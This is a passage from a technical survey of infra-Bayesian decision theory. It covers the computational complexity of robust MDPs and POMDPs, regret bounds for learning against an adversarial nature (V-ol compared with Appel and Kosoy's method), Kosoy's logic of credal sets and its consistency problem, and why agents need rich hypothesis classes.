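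Planning in a robust MDP whose transition sets are given as lists of corners is therefore as hard as solving a turn-based stochastic game. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) recounts Andersson and Miltersen's proof that finding optimal strategies in zero-sum games with perfect information is polynomial-time equivalent to finding them in Condon's simple stochastic games. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for simple stochastic games was an open problem for decades. Suilen and Pérez showed that a polynomial-time planner for robust MDPs with arbitrary γ would also solve parity games in polynomial time, which is another long-standing open problem.

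Faster algorithms for both problems appeared in the autumn of 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results as of early October, includes quasipolynomial algorithms for stochastic and parity games. Quasipolynomial running times, such as n^(log n), grow faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) also covers simple stochastic games, whose values are the fixed point of a map that brings any two guesses closer together. By late November there was a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, which Kalai (2026) lists among the month's advances in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*.

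Exact planning is therefore possible in polynomial time for any γ if the input lists the corners of each credal set. If the input gives inequalities instead, proving the same result requires a further argument, because a short list of inequalities can describe a set with exponentially many corners, and translating the problem into a game would require listing them all. Parity games are no longer a reason to think such an argument is impossible.

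### Linked choices

All of these results rely on rectangularity, which means that nature chooses separately at each state and action. The definition of a robust MDP above includes this property. In the tiger example, poor connectivity might also raise the risk under the anti-poaching programme. A rectangular model would then let nature choose poor connectivity for one action and good connectivity for the other. The model would still be a true hypothesis, but it would omit that both risks depend on the same connectivity.

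Ignoring links between transition probabilities can greatly reduce the reward an agent can guarantee. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 with probability y and another does so with probability 1 − y, and nature picks y between 0 and 1 before it sees the agent's action. The agent can guarantee an expected reward of 0.5 by tossing a fair coin to choose between them. A rectangular model lets nature set both probabilities to zero, which reduces the guaranteed reward to zero.

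Some planners assume s-rectangularity, which lets the transition probabilities of different actions in the same state depend on each other, but not those of different states. The best policy may then have to randomise. Zhong and Ye showed that its probabilities can be irrational even if every number in the problem is rational, so no linear program with rational coefficients can produce them directly. Suilen and Pérez proved that a computer can use polynomial memory to decide whether some policy guarantees a given reward, but this may still take exponential time.

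Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013) that evaluating even a fixed policy is NP-hard when the transition probabilities of different states can be linked. Suppose a logical formula is made of clauses such as "x or not-y or z", and nature chooses a probability p_x for each variable x. The process picks a clause at random and visits a state for each of its three terms. At the state for x it exits with probability p_x, and at the state for not-y with probability 1 − p_y. If it passes all three states without exiting, the agent receives a reward of 1. Nature can reduce the expected reward to zero only if some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-complete. The agent makes no choices in this example. The problem is hard because nature must use the same p_x in every clause that contains x,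 a link that rectangularity would forbid.

### Learning while nature plays

Most research on robust reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can train on a central model of a known kind. In the usual arrangement, as Appel and Kosoy describe it, the agent trains in a simulator and then works in the physical world. The simulator is an ordinary MDP, and each credal set is a ball around one of its transition distributions, large enough to cover the simulator's errors. The probabilities stay fixed during training, so the agent can estimate them by averaging and consider the worst case only when planning. This works if the simulator is accurate enough and simple enough for the realizability assumption to hold inside it.

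An infra-Bayesian agent learns from the real environment, where nature is already choosing the transition probabilities, and has no such centre to sample from. It also doesn't know the credal sets in advance. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how the robot moves and how the objects it handles behave, but the people around it may react to its earlier behaviour in ways that no fixed distribution captures.

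*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem as a game against an opponent whose moves the agent cannot see. Each episode has H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. The game restarts after each episode, so the results would not apply to a tiger population, which can die out only once.

The paper first proves that an agent may need exponentially many episodes to match the best policy in hindsight. The example is a combination lock with H binary digits. At each step the agent is in one of two states, and only one sequence of choices leads to the reward at the end. The opponent relabels the states at random in every episode, so the agent can't tell from the states it visits whether it is still on the right path. It therefore has to guess the whole combination, as if it faced a bandit with 2^H arms. Its regret over T episodes is at least of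 order √(2^H T) or T, whichever is smaller. For H = 30, it would need about a billion episodes to make much progress.

Tian and colleagues therefore measured maximin regret, with the opponent in the role of nature. Their algorithm, V-ol, works as follows.

1. Start with an estimate V_h(s) = H for every state s and step h, and choose actions uniformly at random.
2. At step h in state s, draw an action and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
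3. Move V_h(s) part of the way towards r + V_{h+1}(s′), plus a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits to s.
4. Count H − r − V_{h+1}(s′) as the loss of the chosen action, and update the action probabilities for this state and step with a version of Exp3.

V-ol learns without estimating the transition probabilities, which may keep changing, and without solving any linear programs or games. Each step takes time proportional to the number of actions. The agent stores about SAH numbers, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps, so ten states, four actions and five steps require about 200.

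The step size in the update matters a great deal. After t visits, V-ol moves its estimate by a fraction (GH+1)/(GH+t), so a larger G gives more weight to recent experience. Ignoring constants, logarithms and a term that does not grow with T, the regret is at most

√(G H⁵ S A T) + TH/G.

Bai and colleagues designed an earlier version of the method, with G = 1, for training both players together. With G = 1, the bound exceeds TH, the largest reward available, so it guarantees nothing. If T is at least H³SA, the best choice of G balances the bound's two terms and gives regret of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3).

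This bound doesn't depend on the number of moves open to the opponent, which matters for robust MDPs because nature can have very many. In Tian and colleagues' games the players move at the same time, whereas in a robust MDP nature responds to the agent's action. A robust MDP becomes such a game if nature's move is a plan that assigns a distribution to each possible action. With four actions and 184,756 corners per credal set, nature has about 10²¹ plans, but the agent's regret bound and running time stay the same. V-ol is therefore an efficient learner for small episodic robust MDPs, the kind of learner that Kosoy's notes said "probably" exists.

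Appel and Kosoy improved the dependence on T. They treat each policy for a whole episode as a single action, apply their Estimations to Decisions method, and obtain regret of order H√(S³AT). This takes a lot of computing time, because the general method needs a variable for each deterministic policy. With ten states, four actions and five steps, there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, such policies.

Which guarantee is better depends mainly on the number of states. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Appel and Kosoy's formula gives the smaller value once T exceeds S⁷A/H⁶, which is 2,560 for S = 10, A = 4 and H = 5. At that point both formulas give 16,000, which is uninformative because the maximum total reward is 12,800. Appel and Kosoy's bound becomes informative after 4,000 episodes and V-ol's after 5,000. After a million episodes, Appel and Kosoy's bound on regret per episode is about 0.32 and V-ol's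 is about 0.85, out of a maximum of 5. With a hundred states, V-ol has the better guarantee until about 26 billion episodes.

| | V-ol | Appel and Kosoy |
|---|---|---|
| Regret over T episodes | H²(SAT²)^(1/3) | H√(S³AT) |
| Computationally efficient | yes | no |
| Regret per episode after a million episodes (S = 10, A = 4, H = 5) | 0.85 | 0.32 |

Appel and Kosoy left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T, multiplied by a polynomial in H, S and A. Such algorithms exist for ordinary MDPs. Tian and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to opponents that play suboptimally. V-ol's estimates are optimistic, and against such opponents they can stay well above the guaranteed value forever, whereas the standard proofs of √T regret require the estimates to converge to that value. This does not hurt the agent in practice, because its actual rewards also approach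 the higher estimates.

Xie and colleagues published an efficient algorithm with √T regret for zero-sum Markov games in 2020, but it doesn't directly apply to robust MDPs because, as Appel and Kosoy point out, the player has to observe the opponent's action. In a robust MDP that action is the distribution nature picked, and the agent only sees one state drawn from it. The regret bound also grows with the number of opponent actions to the power 3/2. If nature has 184,756 corners to choose from, this factor alone is about 80 million. The new polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic games doesn't directly help either, since it finds the best strategy for a game whose rules are already known.

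## Hidden states and logical languages

Agents often cannot see the full state of their environment. A doctor, for example, may see a patient's symptoms but not their cause. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) has states and transition probabilities like an MDP, but the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state. In a robust POMDP, nature picks the distribution of each state, including the first, from a credal set. Infra-Bayesian texts call this an infra-POMDP or supra-POMDP.

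### Laws as hidden-state processes

Robust POMDPs can express exactly the same hypotheses as crisp causal laws. A law becomes a robust POMDP if each hidden state consists of one allowed environment and the history so far. Nature picks the environment at the start. After each action, the process draws an observation from that environment's distribution and adds it to the history, and the agent sees only the latest observation. Choosing at the start does not restrict nature, because an environment already specifies a response to every possible history. Conversely, every rule nature could use to choose transitions in a robust POMDP determines an environment, and these environments together generate a law. Robust MDPs, whose states are visible, cannot express every law.

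This construction usually produces infinitely many states because histories can have any length, but many laws need only a few states. For the two-armed machine, a state only has to record whether the last pull paid.

Planning can be hard even with few hidden states. A variant of the earlier example with logical clauses shows why. One clause of a formula is drawn at random and hidden from the agent, which then chooses a value for each variable in turn and receives a reward of 1 if its choices satisfy the clause. The agent doesn't know which clause was drawn, so it can be certain of the reward only if a single assignment satisfies every clause. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-complete, although 50 variables and 200 clauses require only about 20,000 states. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning over a limited number of steps in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete,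 which makes it one of the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. Ordinary POMDPs are robust POMDPs whose credal sets have one member each, so planning with crisp causal laws is at least as hard. Only restricted classes of laws can allow efficient planning, unless every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time algorithm.

One such restriction is that the agent can always work out the hidden state. In a regular decision process, the agent knows the first state, and each later state follows from the previous state, the action and the new observation. An agent that knows the rules can therefore keep track of the state and plan backwards as in a robust MDP.

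Learning the rules may still take too long, as with Tian and colleagues' combination lock. About 60 states are enough to describe a lock with 30 binary digits, but if the lock gives no feedback until the agent has entered all 30 digits, the agent has to try about half a billion combinations on average.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* reports a general learnability theorem by Kosoy for robust POMDPs with finitely many states in which the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever nature does. A lock that resets after each attempt meets these conditions, so a learnable class may still require exponentially many observations.

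Even a simple regular process can have too many states to list if it tracks many variables. In *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, Cataltepe and Kosoy (2024) developed a language for building large automata from small parts, in which machines can construct and run other machines. They proved sufficient conditions for these machines to run in polynomial time. Their results cover deterministic machines without credal sets, and running a machine quickly is easier than planning or learning with it.

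### A logic of credal sets

Kosoy has also proposed describing hypotheses with logical formulas. The length of the formulas would measure how simple a hypothesis is, and the agent could give simpler hypotheses more weight.

In the most basic version, each proposition stands for a credal set. "True" is the set of all distributions and "false" is the empty set. "a and b" is the intersection of two credal sets, and "a or b" is their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains both. Formulas cannot contain "not" or "if", but a theory can state that a implies b, meaning that a's credal set lies inside b's.

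In this logic, unlike in classical logic, "and" does not distribute over "or". Suppose a, b and c put a coin's probability of heads in [0.2, 0.4], [0.6, 0.8] and [0.45, 0.55]. Then "a or b" is [0.2, 0.8], which contains c, so "c and (a or b)" is the same as c. But "(c and a) or (c and b)" is false, because c overlaps with neither a nor b.

Richer versions add quantifiers, types and function symbols. A theory can then describe a robust POMDP with one symbol for the initial state and one for the transitions under each action. For example, suppose a process starts in one of two states with equal probability, and the agent can keep the state or switch it. Nine sentences specify this process, one for the start and eight for the combinations of action, current state and next state. If a theory has several models, the agent can combine the laws they define by taking convex hulls, so that nature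 chooses among the models.

In the higher-order version, propositions can also be about other propositions. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* tries to repair the semantics of this version, which requires every logical operation to be continuous. "And" is not continuous when there are infinitely many outcomes. Suppose one proposition places a particle exactly at 0.5 and another places it at 0.5 + 1/n. For every n, the two contradict each other, so joining them with "and" gives a contradiction. In the limit they become the same proposition, and joining it with itself gives no contradiction.

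The jump does not occur with finitely many outcomes, because the logic uses infra-Bayesianism's more general objects, whose probabilities may sum to less than 1. For example, a fair coin and a coin with a 0.51 chance of heads share 0.99 of their probability mass. But there are infinitely many propositions about even a finite set, so the jump returns once propositions can be about propositions.

The researchers first tried allowing discontinuous functions, but then translating a proposition through two functions in turn did not always give the same result as translating it through their composition. They also tried blurring each proposition to include distributions near the original ones. This made "and" continuous, but "and" could still magnify small differences, and repeated use could magnify them without limit. None of their candidates worked, and they could not tell whether the obstacle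 was technical or more fundamental. They could still use first-order logic on finite sets, which was enough for all their examples.

### Testing a theory for consistency

An agent that uses theories as hypotheses needs to recognise theories that have no model, because it should discard them. Recognising them is NP-hard in classical propositional logic. Kosoy conjectured that it takes only polynomial time in the basic infra-Bayesian logic if every credal set is affine, meaning defined by linear equations. Under this restriction, "a or b" has to be the smallest affine credal set that contains both a and b.

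As a test case, Kosoy considered a similar logic in which propositions are subspaces of a finite-dimensional vector space. "False" is the zero subspace and "true" is the whole space. "And" is intersection, and "a or b" is the sum of the two subspaces, which contains every vector obtained by adding a vector in a to one in b. She proposed to check a theory with a linear program that has a number x_a between 0 and 1 for every proposition a:

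- x_false = 0 and x_true = 1
- x_a ≤ x_b whenever a implies b
- x_(a and b) + x_(a or b) = x_a + x_b

Every consistent theory gives a solution, because x_a can be the dimension of a divided by the dimension of the whole space. Kosoy conjectured that the converse holds if one first adds certain implications that follow from the theory. One of her rules is that if d implies both a and b, then d implies "a and b".

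Suppose a theory has three propositions, and the conjunction of any two is false while their disjunction is true. Classically, this theory is inconsistent. The second and third propositions would both be equivalent to the negation of the first, and two equivalent propositions cannot have a false conjunction and a true disjunction. But three different lines through the origin of a plane satisfy the theory, since any two of them meet only at the origin and together span the plane. The linear program correctly accepts the theory, with every x equal to 1/2.

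The added implications are necessary because the linear program alone can accept a contradictory theory. Suppose a and b imply each other, "a and b" is false, and "a or b" is true. Then a and b are the same subspace, which would have to be both zero and the whole space, yet the linear program alone accepts x_a = x_b = 1/2. With Kosoy's rules, a implies "a and b", and therefore "false", which forces x_a to be 0. The corresponding rule for "or" forces x_a to be 1, so the program has no solution.

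Kosoy's conjecture about the test case is false. Herrmann, Tsukamoto and Ziegler (2016), in *On the consistency problem for modular lattices and related structures*, proved that no algorithm can decide whether such a theory has a model in some finite-dimensional real vector space. This holds even for theories with only five variables.

Their proof relies on Bridson and Wilton's theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a set of equations has a non-trivial solution in some finite group. Matrices can represent any finite group, so Herrmann and colleagues translate the equations into statements about subspaces by representing each matrix as a subspace. They split the space into four parts of equal dimension and use the matrix's graph, which pairs each vector in the first part with its image in the second. They express matrix multiplication through sums and intersections of subspaces, and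 add a condition that excludes the trivial solution in which every matrix is the identity. An algorithm that tests consistency for subspaces would therefore also solve the group problem.

The proof depends on having no limit on the dimension of the vector spaces. For a fixed dimension, a theory becomes a system of polynomial equations, which an algorithm can solve, though perhaps slowly. But no computable function of a theory's length bounds the dimension its models may need. In one family of theories, the description length grows like log n, while the smallest model has dimension 4(n − 1).

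*Non-unitary quantum logic*, another SERI MATS post, gives an explicit theory that the linear program wrongly accepts. The theory describes a finite projective plane, in which any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet in exactly one point. Setting x to 1/3 for every point and 2/3 for every line satisfies the program. But points and lines that are subspaces must satisfy Desargues' theorem, a rule about where the sides of two triangles meet. Some finite projective planes violate this theorem, so their theories have no model. The smallest such plane has 91 points.

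These results do not settle the affine conjecture, because affine credal sets combine differently from subspaces. The distributions over three outcomes form a triangle, and a linear equation can restrict them to a chord across it. Let a, b and c be the chords on which the first outcome has probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. No two of these chords meet, and any two generate the whole triangle, so the linear program must set each x to 1/2, as with the three lines. Now let p and q be two different points on c. Each point lies off a and generates the whole triangle together with a, so x_p and x_q must also be 1/2. But "p and q" is false and "p or q" is c, so the dimension equation would require 1/2 + 1/2 = 0 + 1/2. The program therefore rejects a theory that has an affine model. Kosoy thought her algorithm would extend naturally to credal sets, but this example shows that the dimension equation would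 have to change.

The theorem on subspaces limits how far the affine logic can be extended. If there are finitely many outcomes and a distribution u gives each a positive probability, then every affine credal set containing u corresponds to a linear subspace, made up of the directions from u along the set. "And" and "or" work on these credal sets exactly as they do on subspaces. If the language had a symbol for such a distribution, it could express every theory about subspaces, and no algorithm could decide consistency. Kosoy's basic language has no such symbol, so her affine conjecture remains open.

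*Infra-Bayesian Logic* also mentions an alternative that describes hypotheses with programs. A program can consult an oracle that may give any answers, and the corresponding law combines the environments produced by all possible oracles. The agent wouldn't have to check logical theories for consistency, but the cryptographic limit on efficient learning would still apply to a class of all short, fast programs.

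### Why rich classes matter

Small hypothesis classes make planning and learning easier, but their regret bounds guarantee less about an agent's behaviour. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with policies that have low regret but behave absurdly.

Suppose an agent loses 3 whenever it observes a 1, and it can also take a pointless action that adds 1 to its loss. One policy takes the pointless action as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, and stops permanently when the pattern breaks. If the pattern never breaks, the policy needlessly loses 1 per round. But if all hypotheses are robust bandits, its long-run regret per round is zero under every one of them, because a nature with enough control to sustain the pattern could instead produce a 1 every time. The agent would then lose 3 per round, compared with an average of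 2.5 under the alternating pattern, including the pointless action.

A richer class can rule out some of these policies, even if none of its laws describes the environment completely. Suppose another policy takes the pointless action as long as the 1s appear exactly in rounds whose number is square-free (not divisible by any square above 1). About 61 per cent of numbers are square-free, so the agent loses about 2.8 per round under this pattern. Adding a law that requires a 0 in every round divisible by 4 or 9, and leaves the other rounds open, rules this policy out. A sensible agent loses at most 2 per round under this law, because only two-thirds of the rounds are open, so the policy has a regret of about 0.8 per round. A robust POMDP with 36 states can express this law, since it only has to count rounds in cycles of 36.

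But any manageable class will miss some patterns, and the researcher calls the general guarantees proved so far "pretty weak". In another example, an agent has learned that a hot stove burns its hand, but its laws don't cover the weather or finding coins, so it plans for the worst about both. If the rain stops and it finds a coin, it may be doing so much better than its laws guarantee that it could touch the stove and still have no regret.

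One proposed remedy is to add laws that limit the average loss from unexplained events. A limit over a fixed period fails if good and bad spells keep getting longer. A limit over the agent's whole lifetime would violate the definition of learnability, which does not let hypotheses depend on how long the agent expects to live.

A regret bound permits touching the stove but does not require it. An algorithm such as IUCB follows the best policy for a plausible hypothesis, so it has no reason to touch the stove unless such a policy includes doing so. Backward planning also helps, because it finds the best action even in situations that a hostile nature would never allow. The scholar expects policies that are optimal for a prior over laws to behave more sensibly than policies that only have low regret, but finding the optimal policies is usually intractable.

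Kosoy sketches an argument that an agent must learn a large class of environments to succeed in a sufficiently complex one. Suppose no finite program can generate the environment, but some computable policy achieves the best possible long-run reward in it. If the policy were optimal in no other environment, the policy and the reward function together would define the environment in finitely many bits. Kosoy considers this impossible and concludes that the policy must succeed in infinitely many environments, which makes it a learning algorithm for all of them. Selecting agents for their performance in such an environment would therefore produce learners. A rigorous version of the argument would need a suitable measure of complexity, because a finite definition is not always a program. Kosoy also expects it to need a specific regret bound in place of the long-run limit.

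Such an environment could be the limit of a sequence of regular decision processes with credal sets, each more detailed than the last. Every refinement involves arbitrary choices, so most of the resulting environments have no finite description. An algorithm that can learn any finite process of this kind in which the agent can get from any state to any other would succeed in all of these environments.

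*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also derives properties that successful agents must have. When part of the state is hidden, they need a memory that works like a set of beliefs and supports predictions.

Neither argument gives a fast learning algorithm. Kosoy thinks her sketch could be limited to policies that need only polynomial memory, but sees no obvious way to tighten the limit further. Such policies could still take exponential time.
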